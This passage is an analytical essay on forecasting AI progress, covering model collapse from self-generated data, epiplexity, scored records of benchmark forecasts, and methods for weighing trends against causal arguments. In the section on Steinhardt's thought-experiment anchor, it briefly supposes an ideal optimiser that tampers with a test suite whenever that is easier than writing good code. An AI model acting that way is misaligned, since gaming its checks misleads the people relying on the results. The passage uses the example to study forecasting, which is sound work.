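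A new model trained only on text that another model generated can't learn more about the world than the first model's training text contained. Some observers therefore expected models to stagnate when human text ran out, or to deteriorate as generated text filled the web.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested the second expectation in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new data set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The models got worse with each generation, and unusual content disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

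Chance alone can produce this loss. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of the original text, and each generation trains on a sample of 1,000 words from the previous model. The word has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first sample. A model trained only on that sample will never produce the word, so no later generation can recover it.

The result depended on discarding the real data. When Shumailov's team kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation, the models deteriorated only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the real data and added each generation's output to it, which prevented collapse in small models of text, images and molecules. They also proved that in linear regression, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replace the previous data, so it is ten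 times as large after ten generations. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its original level.

Developers who keep their old data can therefore avoid collapse. In RL, a model can also improve by training on its own output, despite the inequality, because one of the inequality's conditions doesn't hold. When a checker runs a model's program against tests, the result depends on the tests as well as on the model. If the model then trains only on the programs that passed, the selection has added information that the model's output didn't contain.

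### Self-play and epiplexity

Self-play is harder to explain. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's training algorithm fit into a short program, so by the usual measures they contain almost no information. Yet training produced a network with megabytes of parameters, and it played better than any human.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the puzzle to a hidden assumption in standard information theory that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out the best move in every chess position from the rules alone, so a million games would add no information. Similarly, the product of two large primes determines both, although finding them may take an impractical amount of computation.

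Their alternative measures what an observer with limited computation can learn. For data X and a time limit T, it considers every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within the limit. The best program is the one with the lowest total of

length of P in bits + average of log₂(1/P(X))

For the best program, the first part is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that the observer can learn. The second part is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random. A string of alternating zeros and ones has little of either. The output of a secure random-number generator has very little epiplexity but a lot of time-bounded entropy. If the generator stretches a 128-bit key to a million bits, the output's ordinary entropy is at most 128 bits, but its time-bounded entropy is nearly a million bits for an observer who can't break the generator. A deterministic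 program can therefore increase time-bounded entropy, though it can't increase ordinary entropy.

In that example, computation creates only apparent randomness. Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to test whether it can also create learnable structure. A cellular automaton here is a row of on-or-off cells, with a fixed rule that sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

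| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeats regularly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Looks random | High | Low |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Medium | High |

The models soon learned rule 15 completely, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54 as training compute increased. The programs for the three rules are almost equally short and take the same time to run, so the value of generated data for training depends on the process that generates them, not just on how much computation it uses.

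The order of the data can also matter. The team trained models on chess games recorded in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the position first. By the standard measure, both formats contain the same information. Working out the moves from the position is harder, and with enough compute, the models trained with the position first had a higher loss but learned more structure.

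The data processing inequality still holds, but it was wrong to assume that the information it limits is the same as what a model can usefully learn. Computation can turn knowledge implicit in the rules of a game or a set of mathematical axioms into a form that a limited learner can use. It can't reveal facts about the world that the data and the checker leave undetermined, such as yesterday's temperature in Lima.

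Epiplexity is not yet much use for predicting how much self-generated data will improve language models. To estimate it, researchers have to train models on the data and measure how the loss falls. Their two methods of doing this can give estimates that differ several-fold, although they usually rank data sets in a similar order. Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure a model learns will help with any particular task.

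## The record of forecasts: who was closer, and why

Since 2021, several groups have recorded numerical forecasts of AI progress and compared them with what happened. Most forecasters underestimated progress before 2025. Some overestimated it in 2025, and early results suggest that many underestimated it in 2026.

### Two benchmarks that moved faster than expected

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks. Two of them were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions up to postgraduate level. The other two tested computer vision, one with video clips and one with photographs altered to mislead the program. The forecasters competed for prizes on the platform Hypermind and used a mixture of methods,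 including trend extrapolation. In *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022), Steinhardt compared their first forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video clips (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered photographs (adversarial CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges that forecasters had thought 90% likely to contain them. The best system had scored 6.9% on MATH when the contest began. The forecasters expected 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly high, but AI came close to that score in 2022. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to forecast the MATH score for 2026. The 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

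The jump on MATH came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google released the result on the last day that counted, so the forecasters would have looked much better if the deadline had been a day earlier. Extending the trend on MATH would not have helped them, because the benchmark was new and its few scores were all low. A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, for example, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

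In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and he later scored them in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023). The best MATH score was 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had given a lower score a 41% chance. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well, but Hypermind's forecast for MMLU was again far too low.

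Unusually, Steinhardt had also published his reasoning in advance. For MATH, he looked at the overall trend, then listed specific improvements that developers might make and estimated how much each would add. He identified most of the right ones, but he forgot that larger models usually train on more text, which lowered his estimate. He also forgot that the next record-holder might have less specialised training than Minerva, which raised it. The actual record-holder, a version of GPT-4, had extra mathematical training on 1.5 billion tokens, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. His forecast was accurate partly because these two mistakes offset each other.

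### Experts, superforecasters and a simple rule

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results. The table adds the surprisal of each result in bits.

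| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% (2.2 bits) | 9.3% (3.4 bits) |
| MMLU score | 25% (2.0 bits) | 7.2% (3.8 bits) |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% (1.2 bits) | 20.1% (2.3 bits) |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% (3.5 bits) | 2.3% (5.4 bits) |

In total, the results surprised the experts by 9 bits and the superforecasters by 15. If the four results were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply a probability for the full set about 64 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts would. They were not independent, because all four depended on improvements in the same family of language models. The experts may also have had better information rather than better judgment. In the first round of the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that MATH scores would exceed 55% by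 2024. Steinhardt attributes this forecast to their failure to anticipate Minerva and notes that the experts may have heard about it in time.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the median beat trend extrapolation.

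This is the most direct comparison available between human judgment and a mechanical trend forecast. The trend forecast did better, but partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. For example, they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the actual amount was 0.01 million.

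One error that superforecasters and experts both made on AI was to greatly underestimate growth in training spending. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, superforecasters expected this spending to grow by 6–11% a year and experts by 6–20%. Epoch AI's own range was 34–91%. Training compute has grown at least fourfold a year, mainly through higher spending.

### The forecasts for 2025

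Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most of those who had worked in AI or studied it had five years' experience or less. Half of all participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the participants' median forecasts with the results.

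| Question | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
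| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were much better than those of 2021. Forecasters missed on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified for different reasons. On Cybench, some argued that the tasks were very hard and didn't extend the existing trend, and their forecasts were too low. On SWE-bench Verified, others argued that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve, and their forecasts were too high. A forecaster who always preferred trends would have avoided the first mistake but could easily have made the second.

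Participants could also give a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the result. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of these ranges contained the result, which means they were slightly too wide. For revenue, the question furthest from a benchmark, only 58% did, so participants were overconfident.

Some people predicted much faster progress than occurred. Aidan McLau, for example, gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public statements, rates this prediction as false.

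### AI 2027 and its authors' grades

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a similar scenario in 2021, "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits him with getting most of the earlier scenario right. The exceptions included the board game Diplomacy, at which he expected AI to beat people in 2025. It did so in 2022.

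*AI 2027* is a scenario, not quite a forecast. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in a podcast interview that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). Its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, concludes that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The largest benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the rise was less than a fifth of what was predicted. The leading company's valuation reached $500 billion a few months later than predicted. Its revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

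The 65% figure is an average over categories rather than individual predictions, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The result for METR's 80% time horizon also depends on the comparison. The horizon grew about on schedule compared with a central projection from the forecasters' model (1.04 times the projected pace), but about a third slower than a curve they had published with an error in it (0.66 times the pace).

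If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's move from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, so they moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They based the adjustment on reasoning about the causes of progress, not on the 2025 data.

In 2025, other forecasters were also moving their dates later. But according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), everyone in its sample who changed their date between January and April 2026 made it earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the AI 2027 team's dates also became slightly earlier.

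### Extrapolations that failed

FrontierMath shows how a trend based on few measurements can mislead. Within a month of the benchmark's release, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. In May 2025, a review by Epoch AI predicted that the best score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year and called 75% a reasonable forecast. The prediction was based partly on simulations of future progress from the limited data and on the share of problems at each level of difficulty. The actual result was 40.7%.

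The writer now thinks they read too much into o3's jump. The 25% was also OpenAI's own measurement, while Epoch AI's best recorded score for o3 was 18.7%, so the forecast started from a number that was not comparable with the final result.

Many survey participants made the opposite error on revenue. They assumed that it would keep growing two- to threefold a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Their starting figure was also out of date, though even threefold growth from the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

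Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors model made a longer-range forecast, estimating when AI would become transformative. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Scott Alexander judges that its premises were impressively accurate but its conclusion was 20 years too late. Because transformative AI has not arrived, only the model's inputs can be checked so far.

Alexander's explanation, quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, is that Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation but greatly underestimated how far algorithmic progress would reduce the compute needed for a given result. She put that progress at 30% a year, and Alexander puts the true rate at 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%.

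Cotra's figure came mainly from measurements of how much less compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet. Later research found much faster progress on harder tasks, where more improvements remained to be made. The AlexNet trend was real, but it didn't apply to the most advanced AI. Cotra had said she was least certain about this input. She later placed third among the 421 participants in the 2025 survey, so the error doesn't show she was a poor forecaster.

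### A panel's forecast for 2026

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel how long METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 hours from superforecasters and 3 hours from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

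One model thus accounted for most of the growth that the panel expected by December. The panel's forecast implies a doubling time of 216 days from the start of the survey, close to the long-run average of 210 days. At METR's more recent doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon would have reached 5.8 hours by the end of the year. The panel seems to have expected progress to return to its older, slower rate.

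The experts' median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. If the horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, a model would reach eight hours about six months after the Mythos result. This is one of the few forecasts for which a slowdown and a continued trend would soon produce clearly different outcomes.

### Ord's forecast after a year

Ord argued in October 2025 that the easy ways to scale up RL were running out and that, because RL is inefficient, developers would get less progress from additional compute. He had also argued that RL would make progress less general. He gave no benchmark score or date that would prove him wrong, so the best available test is to compare capability measures from around then with later ones.

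| Measure | Around October 2025 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5) | About a working week (November 2026, as Faisal reports it) |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 32 minutes (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) | 3 hours 6 minutes (Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026) |
| Epoch's Capabilities Index | 150 (GPT-5) | 166 (GPT-6 Astra) |

METR changed its tasks between these dates, so its figures are only roughly comparable, but no plausible correction would make them show a slowdown. Epoch's index rose at about 15 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 since late 2024. Using Anthropic's version of the index, METR's staff found that the rate of progress had nearly doubled since October 2025, the month Ord's essay appeared. If the essay is read as predicting that overall progress would slow within a year, that prediction was wrong.

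Ord's claim about compute is harder to test, because overall progress has several causes. Suppose an index rises by 14 points in each of two years. In the first year, RL compute contributes 8 points, pre-training 2 and better algorithms 4. In the second, they contribute 3, 6 and 5. The contribution of RL compute has fallen by more than half, as Ord would expect, but the index still rises in a straight line.

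Outsiders can't do this accounting for real models, since developers don't publish how much compute they spend on RL. Even total training compute is uncertain. The AI Futures Project guessed in early 2026 that no leading company had completed a training run substantially larger than that of GPT-4.5 (February 2025), but stressed that it was very unsure.

The other causes of progress did change. The loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen faster since February 2026. Models have also become much better at answering without written reasoning, and Epoch AI notes that this improvement doesn't seem to come from RL. METR tentatively estimates that AI's contribution to research explains most of Anthropic's acceleration. All three would allow progress to continue even if Ord were right about RL.

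Ord also expected longer reasoning to impose a lasting cost on users, who pay for inference compute each time they run a model. The evidence here is less favourable to him. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025, but only 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Because GPT-5.2 cost more per token, the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. New abilities can still be expensive when they first appear.

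Models still do badly on some work that is hard to check automatically, such as designing evaluations for METR or doing the jobs of Epoch AI's staff. These results fit Ord's expectation about generality but don't confirm it, because earlier models would probably have failed the same tests. The failures show that progress is uneven, but not that RL has made it more uneven. A proper test would track performance on a fixed set of tasks that training didn't target, starting before large-scale RL began.

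Rapid revenue growth is some reason to doubt that the gains are narrow, since customers rarely pay for benchmark scores. But revenue also rises when companies find new customers for abilities that models already have.

In a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord said he expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027 onwards. Strong progress in 2026 can't refute that forecast, but it is some evidence against his general picture, because a steep decline in returns might already have been visible.

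### What the scores leave out

These records seldom show whether a good forecast came from theory or from trends. Only a few dozen of the 421 people in the 2025 survey explained their answers. Of the 33 explanations for the revenue forecasts, 22 were vague, and in some the forecaster wrote only that they had extended previous trends. Nobody can work out which weighting of theory and trends did best without knowing how people weighted them.

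There are also fewer independent tests than questions, because a single release or deadline can decide a whole set of questions. Minerva upset several groups' forecasts at once, and o3 later moved many others. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, point out that someone who gives an event a high probability by 7 July gets a poor score if it happens on 14 July. To reduce this problem in their survey, they fitted a continuous curve to each person's three answers, which gives a probability for every date.

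Scores are available mostly for short-range forecasts, but many decisions depend on longer-range ones. Machine-learning researchers surveyed by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues in 2019 gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, a forecast that may take decades to score. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to establish whose probabilities are reliable. Short-range success also doesn't clearly identify the best long-range forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in the 2022 tournament between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of long-term risks.

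Finally, the choice of benchmarks biases the record towards fast progress, because researchers tend to follow tests on which models are improving and forecasters then write questions about those tests. Steinhardt's project began with four benchmarks, including one on which progress was slower than expected. His second review concentrated on MATH and MMLU, the two on which progress had been fastest relative to the forecasts.

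## Methods for weighing theory against trends

Past forecasting scores don't show how much weight theory and trends deserve, because so few forecasters explained their answers. Anyone making a new forecast therefore has to choose the weights and defend them. Some people think a long trend should override theoretical objections, some think a sound causal argument should override a trend, and others combine the two in proportions that depend on the question.

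### The case for trends

The best general evidence for extrapolation comes from outside AI. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied the falling costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and polystyrene. They made 6,391 forecasts, each by taking six consecutive years of past data and extending the trend by up to 20 years, without using any information about why the costs were falling. They then compared each forecast with the actual cost. Some trends broke, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless.

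Knowing a plausible cause for a trend may not improve forecasts much. In its general form, Moore's law holds that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage with every doubling of total production, so it includes a plausible cause, that manufacturers learn from experience. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two laws and finds that Wright's predicts only slightly better. When one law's forecast had a large error, the other's usually did too.

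The two laws came so close partly because they give the same forecast when production grows at a steady rate. Suppose cost falls by 20% with every doubling of production, and production doubles every two years. Cost then falls by 20% every two years. The two forecasts differ only when production's growth rate changes. If production starts to double every four years, Wright's law predicts a 20% fall in cost over the next four years, while the old trend predicts 36%.

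Another reason to prefer trends in deep learning is that researchers usually discover what works before anyone can explain it. Nguyen points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that mathematics and code specify a neural network completely, so theorists could in principle predict its behaviour. In practice the calculations are too complicated, so researchers look for regularities by experiment. Trend-followers can also cite the bitter lesson and the failed forecasts about overfitting and compounding errors.

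Farmer and Lafond's test was easier than real forecasting. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the beginning of the record could not have known which ones to drop. Farmer and Lafond also had trouble finding units that stay comparable over time, since a modern television is a much better product than an early one. AI forecasters have the same problem whenever a benchmark saturates and researchers replace it.

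Nguyen also thinks the regularities of deep learning usually hold only in closely related settings. Physicists, by contrast, can use the law of gravity they tested on Earth to predict the orbit of the Moon.

### The case for causal arguments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, argued the opposite in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay is an imaginary dialogue with people who had forecast AI's arrival by comparing computers with brains or with evolution. One of them is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach ten trillion operations a second by about 2010. This was his estimate of the brain's computing power, so he expected human-level AI at about the same time. Supercomputers passed that speed well before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow.

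Moravec extended the right trend but got the wrong date for AI. His graph showed only how much compute would be available. Yudkowsky's explanation for the error is that the date also depends on how much researchers know about building AI and how much compute they need at that level of knowledge.

An invented example shows how much the other two matter. Suppose developers have one unit of compute, and everyone correctly predicts that their compute will double every year. The table gives the time until they have enough.

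| Compute needed with today's knowledge | Need stays constant | Need halves every two years | Need halves every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 units | 10 years | 6.7 years | 3.3 years |
| About 1 million units | 20 years | 13.3 years | 6.7 years |

A perfect forecast of computing power is therefore compatible with dates from three to 20 years away. Yudkowsky adds that comparing computers with the brain can't supply the missing numbers. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year engineers could first power a computer with 20 watts. He thinks comparing amounts of computation is just as invalid, because brains and computers use computation so differently.

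Yudkowsky also argues that a trend on a graph results from underlying causes and can't be expected to continue once they change. Around 2004 he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why Moore's law would keep its pace for decades after AI had matched human intelligence, when AI systems that thought thousands of times faster than people could also design chips. Kurzweil replied that the AI systems' research would keep the law on track. Yudkowsky found this absurd, because human researchers had already produced that pace. METR's tentative finding that AI now speeds up Anthropic's research is a current example of the kind of change he had in mind.

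Yudkowsky's main target was Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors model. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay about the dispute, her report gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky expected it sooner. He argued that an estimate of the compute needed will usually be too high if it is based on the best method known today, because researchers keep looking for methods that need less and rarely forget the ones they have. He thought Cotra's allowance for better algorithms was far too small. By his reckoning, it implied that researchers could match any result of 2021 using the methods of 2006 and about 50 times the compute.

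Events have partly supported both Cotra and Yudkowsky. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review notes that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning and that progress has been mostly smooth, as Cotra's method assumed. But the compute available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the roughly 3.6-fold she had expected. When John Crox put measured growth rates into a later version of the model, its date for human-level AI moved to 2030. The model's structure therefore held up better than Yudkowsky expected, but its error was in the direction he had predicted.

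Yudkowsky's argument indicated the direction of change but not how fast it would happen. He accepts this limit because he thinks people can almost never time a new technology until it is about two years away. He also acknowledges that he sometimes treated his own lower bounds on AI progress as forecasts, and that his reactions to AlphaGo and GPT-3 revealed the mistake.

Causal arguments don't always favour a slowdown. Ord's calculation assumes that developers will keep using roughly today's form of RL, so Yudkowsky's point about cheaper methods counts against it. A forecaster who let causal arguments override the trend would still need a way to choose between Ord's argument and Yudkowsky's.

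### Giving weight to both

Jacob Steinhardt, who commissioned the 2021 benchmark forecasts, argued for combining theory and trends in the blog series "More Is Different for AI". The title comes from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that a large enough change in quantity can produce a change in kind. One of Steinhardt's examples is grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training problems and much later learns the general rule. After 1,000 training steps, it solves all of its training problems but almost no new ones. Its score on new problems rises suddenly after about 100,000 steps and is nearly perfect by a million.

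Steinhardt concludes that pure extrapolation undermines itself, because one trend in AI is that trends break more and more often. He dates four breaks to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. These dates are weak evidence that breaks are becoming more frequent, and he concedes that his choice of examples and the prominence of recent events probably affected the list. The breaks are also compatible with the smooth progress that Astral Codex Ten describes, since a model can gain a new ability while its loss follows the predicted curve.

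When trends are unreliable, forecasters need other starting points, which Steinhardt (2022) calls anchors. Existing AI systems are one and human beings are another. His *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* adds reasoning about imaginary cases, such as an ideal optimiser that pursues its goal by whatever means work best. If it is rewarded only for code that passes a set of tests, this optimiser will tamper with the tests whenever that is easier than writing good code. A forecaster could have predicted this problem without data from any existing model. In the comments, Steinhardt says he makes little use of the human anchor because it contains only one case.

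Steinhardt also argues that experimental findings can remain true for surprisingly long, even when trends break. In 2013 researchers discovered adversarial examples, inputs with tiny alterations that make a network give a wrong answer. As of 2022, he knew of no neural network that was immune to them, although the field had changed enormously. In biology, discoveries from studying viruses that infect bacteria also applied to complex organisms. He stresses that someone still has to work out which finding will generalise and what might stop it.

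A reader objected that those biologists already knew a lot about the complex organisms they hoped to explain. An alien who had studied only bacteria might conclude that humans reproduce by splitting in two. Forecasters of very advanced AI are closer to the alien's position. The objection is weaker for forecasts about next year's models.

In a comment on the series, Steinhardt estimated that machine-learning researchers typically make predictions with 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, by which he means conceptual arguments and thought experiments. He recommended something closer to 50/50. He preferred 70/30 in favour of data, but thought 30/70 was also reasonable. If the trend alone suggests a 20% chance of a slowdown and the theory suggests 80%, a weighted average gives 38% at 70/30 and 62% at 30/70.

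| Weight on trend / theory | Chance of a slowdown |
|---|---|
| 95 / 5 | 23% |
| 70 / 30 | 38% |
| 50 / 50 | 50% |
| 30 / 70 | 62% |
| 5 / 95 | 77% |

In *Anchor weights for ML*, Steinhardt assigns weights to three anchors, with 4 for current machine learning, 3 for complex systems and 2 for thought experiments. He considers it indefensible to weight current machine learning five times as heavily as thought experiments, or the reverse. If he can't rule out a hypothesis from one anchor after thinking about it for an hour, he gives it at least a 30% chance of eventually gaining support from the other two.

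One commenter found it hard to assign any weights without a specific question, since future AI may resemble people in only some respects. Steinhardt agrees that the weights should depend on the question, but he thinks general weights help expose disagreements. Another reader complained that he had given no evidence that philosophical reasoning predicts better. He replied that he was claiming only that the approaches have different strengths. The series does not establish that a 50/50 weighting would have produced better forecasts than 95/5.

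### The probability that an argument is sound

Ord had helped to develop a more explicit method 17 years before his essay on RL. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered scientific reports that put the risk of some catastrophe at, for example, one in a billion. That figure is the risk if the report's argument is sound. A reader should also allow for a flaw in the argument:

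P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

- X is the event.
- A is the statement that the argument is sound.
- P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true.
- P(X|not A) is the probability of X if A is false.

Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of a catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure. Ord and colleagues point out that the correction matters most for extreme probabilities, because such a small chance of a flaw would barely change an estimate of 10%. But arguments about the future of AI are much more likely to be flawed, so the correction can be large even for moderate probabilities.

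"Probing the Improbable" divides the soundness of an argument into three parts. The background theory and the model that applies it to the case must both be adequate, and the calculations must be correct. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, as Newton's mechanics is for the path of an asteroid but not for electrons in an atom. For calculations, the paper suggests one error per 1,000 simple steps as a reasonable estimate, and it cites a sample of papers from two leading journals in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

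In Ord's argument about RL, the background theory is information theory, which nobody disputes, and the calculations are short. Most of the risk lies in the model, and that is where the bridging premises belong. Suppose X is the event that METR's time horizon is growing less than half as fast in 2029 as it is now. An argument for X might need three premises:

1. Rewards will still carry only about one bit per attempt.
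2. Skills learned on short tasks won't carry over well to long ones, so developers will need long rollouts.
3. Better pre-training and better algorithms won't make up for the lost progress.

The probabilities that follow are invented to show the method. If each premise has a 0.7 chance of being true and they are independent, the argument is sound with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Let the chance of a slowdown be 0.8 if the argument is sound, since the effect might arrive after 2029, and 0.2 if it is not, since progress could slow for other reasons. Then

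P(X) = 0.8 × 0.343 + 0.2 × 0.657 = 0.41

A forecaster who found each premise fairly convincing might have expected a probability near 0.8. With ten such premises, the probability would be 0.22, barely above the 0.2 that applies without the argument.

Independence is a strong assumption. A researcher who discovered how to give more informative rewards would also have found a better algorithm, so the first and third premises might well fail together. If all three hold or fail together, the argument is sound with probability 0.7 and the forecast rises to 0.62. If no two can fail at once, the probability of soundness is 0.1 and the forecast falls to 0.26.

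If 0.2 is the estimate from the trend alone, P(A) plays the same role as Steinhardt's weight on theory. Here P(A) is about a third, which happens to match his ratio of 4 to 2 between current systems and thought experiments. The formula derives this weight from the premises of a particular argument, so two people who disagree can find out which premise they disagree about. That would be useful in this field, where Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

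### Updating on a year of progress

The same numbers show how new evidence should change the forecast. Suppose the chance that progress stays on trend in 2027 is 0.8 if the argument is unsound and 0.4 if it is sound. If progress does stay on trend, the probability that the argument is sound becomes

(0.343 × 0.4) / (0.343 × 0.4 + 0.657 × 0.8) = 0.21

The chance of a slowdown falls from 0.41 to 0.32 (0.8 × 0.21 + 0.2 × 0.79). A second year with the same odds would reduce it to 0.27. If progress in 2027 fell below the trend instead, the probability that the argument is sound would be 0.61, and the chance of a slowdown would rise to 0.57.

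The possible updated estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the current estimate. Before the year begins, the chance of on-trend progress is 0.66, and the weighted average of 0.32 and 0.57 is the starting estimate of 0.41. A forecaster who expects next year's evidence to lower the estimate should lower it now. Yudkowsky similarly complained that anyone could predict that new knowledge would reduce the biological forecasts' estimates of required compute.

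The size of the update depends on when the theory predicts an effect. If the argument implies a slowdown only after RL has become a large share of training compute, steady progress before that point is almost equally likely whether or not the argument is sound, so the forecast should stay near 0.41. Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards, so strong progress in 2028 should count against his view more than strong progress in 2026. Theorists make this calculation possible by saying in advance what they expect and by when. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that governments name observable triggers for reconsidering their plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own.

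### How uncertainty grows with distance

Trend forecasts need their own estimate of error. Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. In each period it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. A forecaster estimates the drift from the average of the last m changes and extends it τ periods ahead. The variance of the error is then proportional to

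τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the shocks that will occur before the forecast date. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which the forecaster multiplies by τ when extending the line. The next table applies the formula to a capability with eight past changes and shocks that typically add or remove half a doubling per period.

| Periods ahead (τ) | Future shocks (τ) | Error in the drift (τ²/8) | Total | Typical error |
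|---|---|---|---|---|
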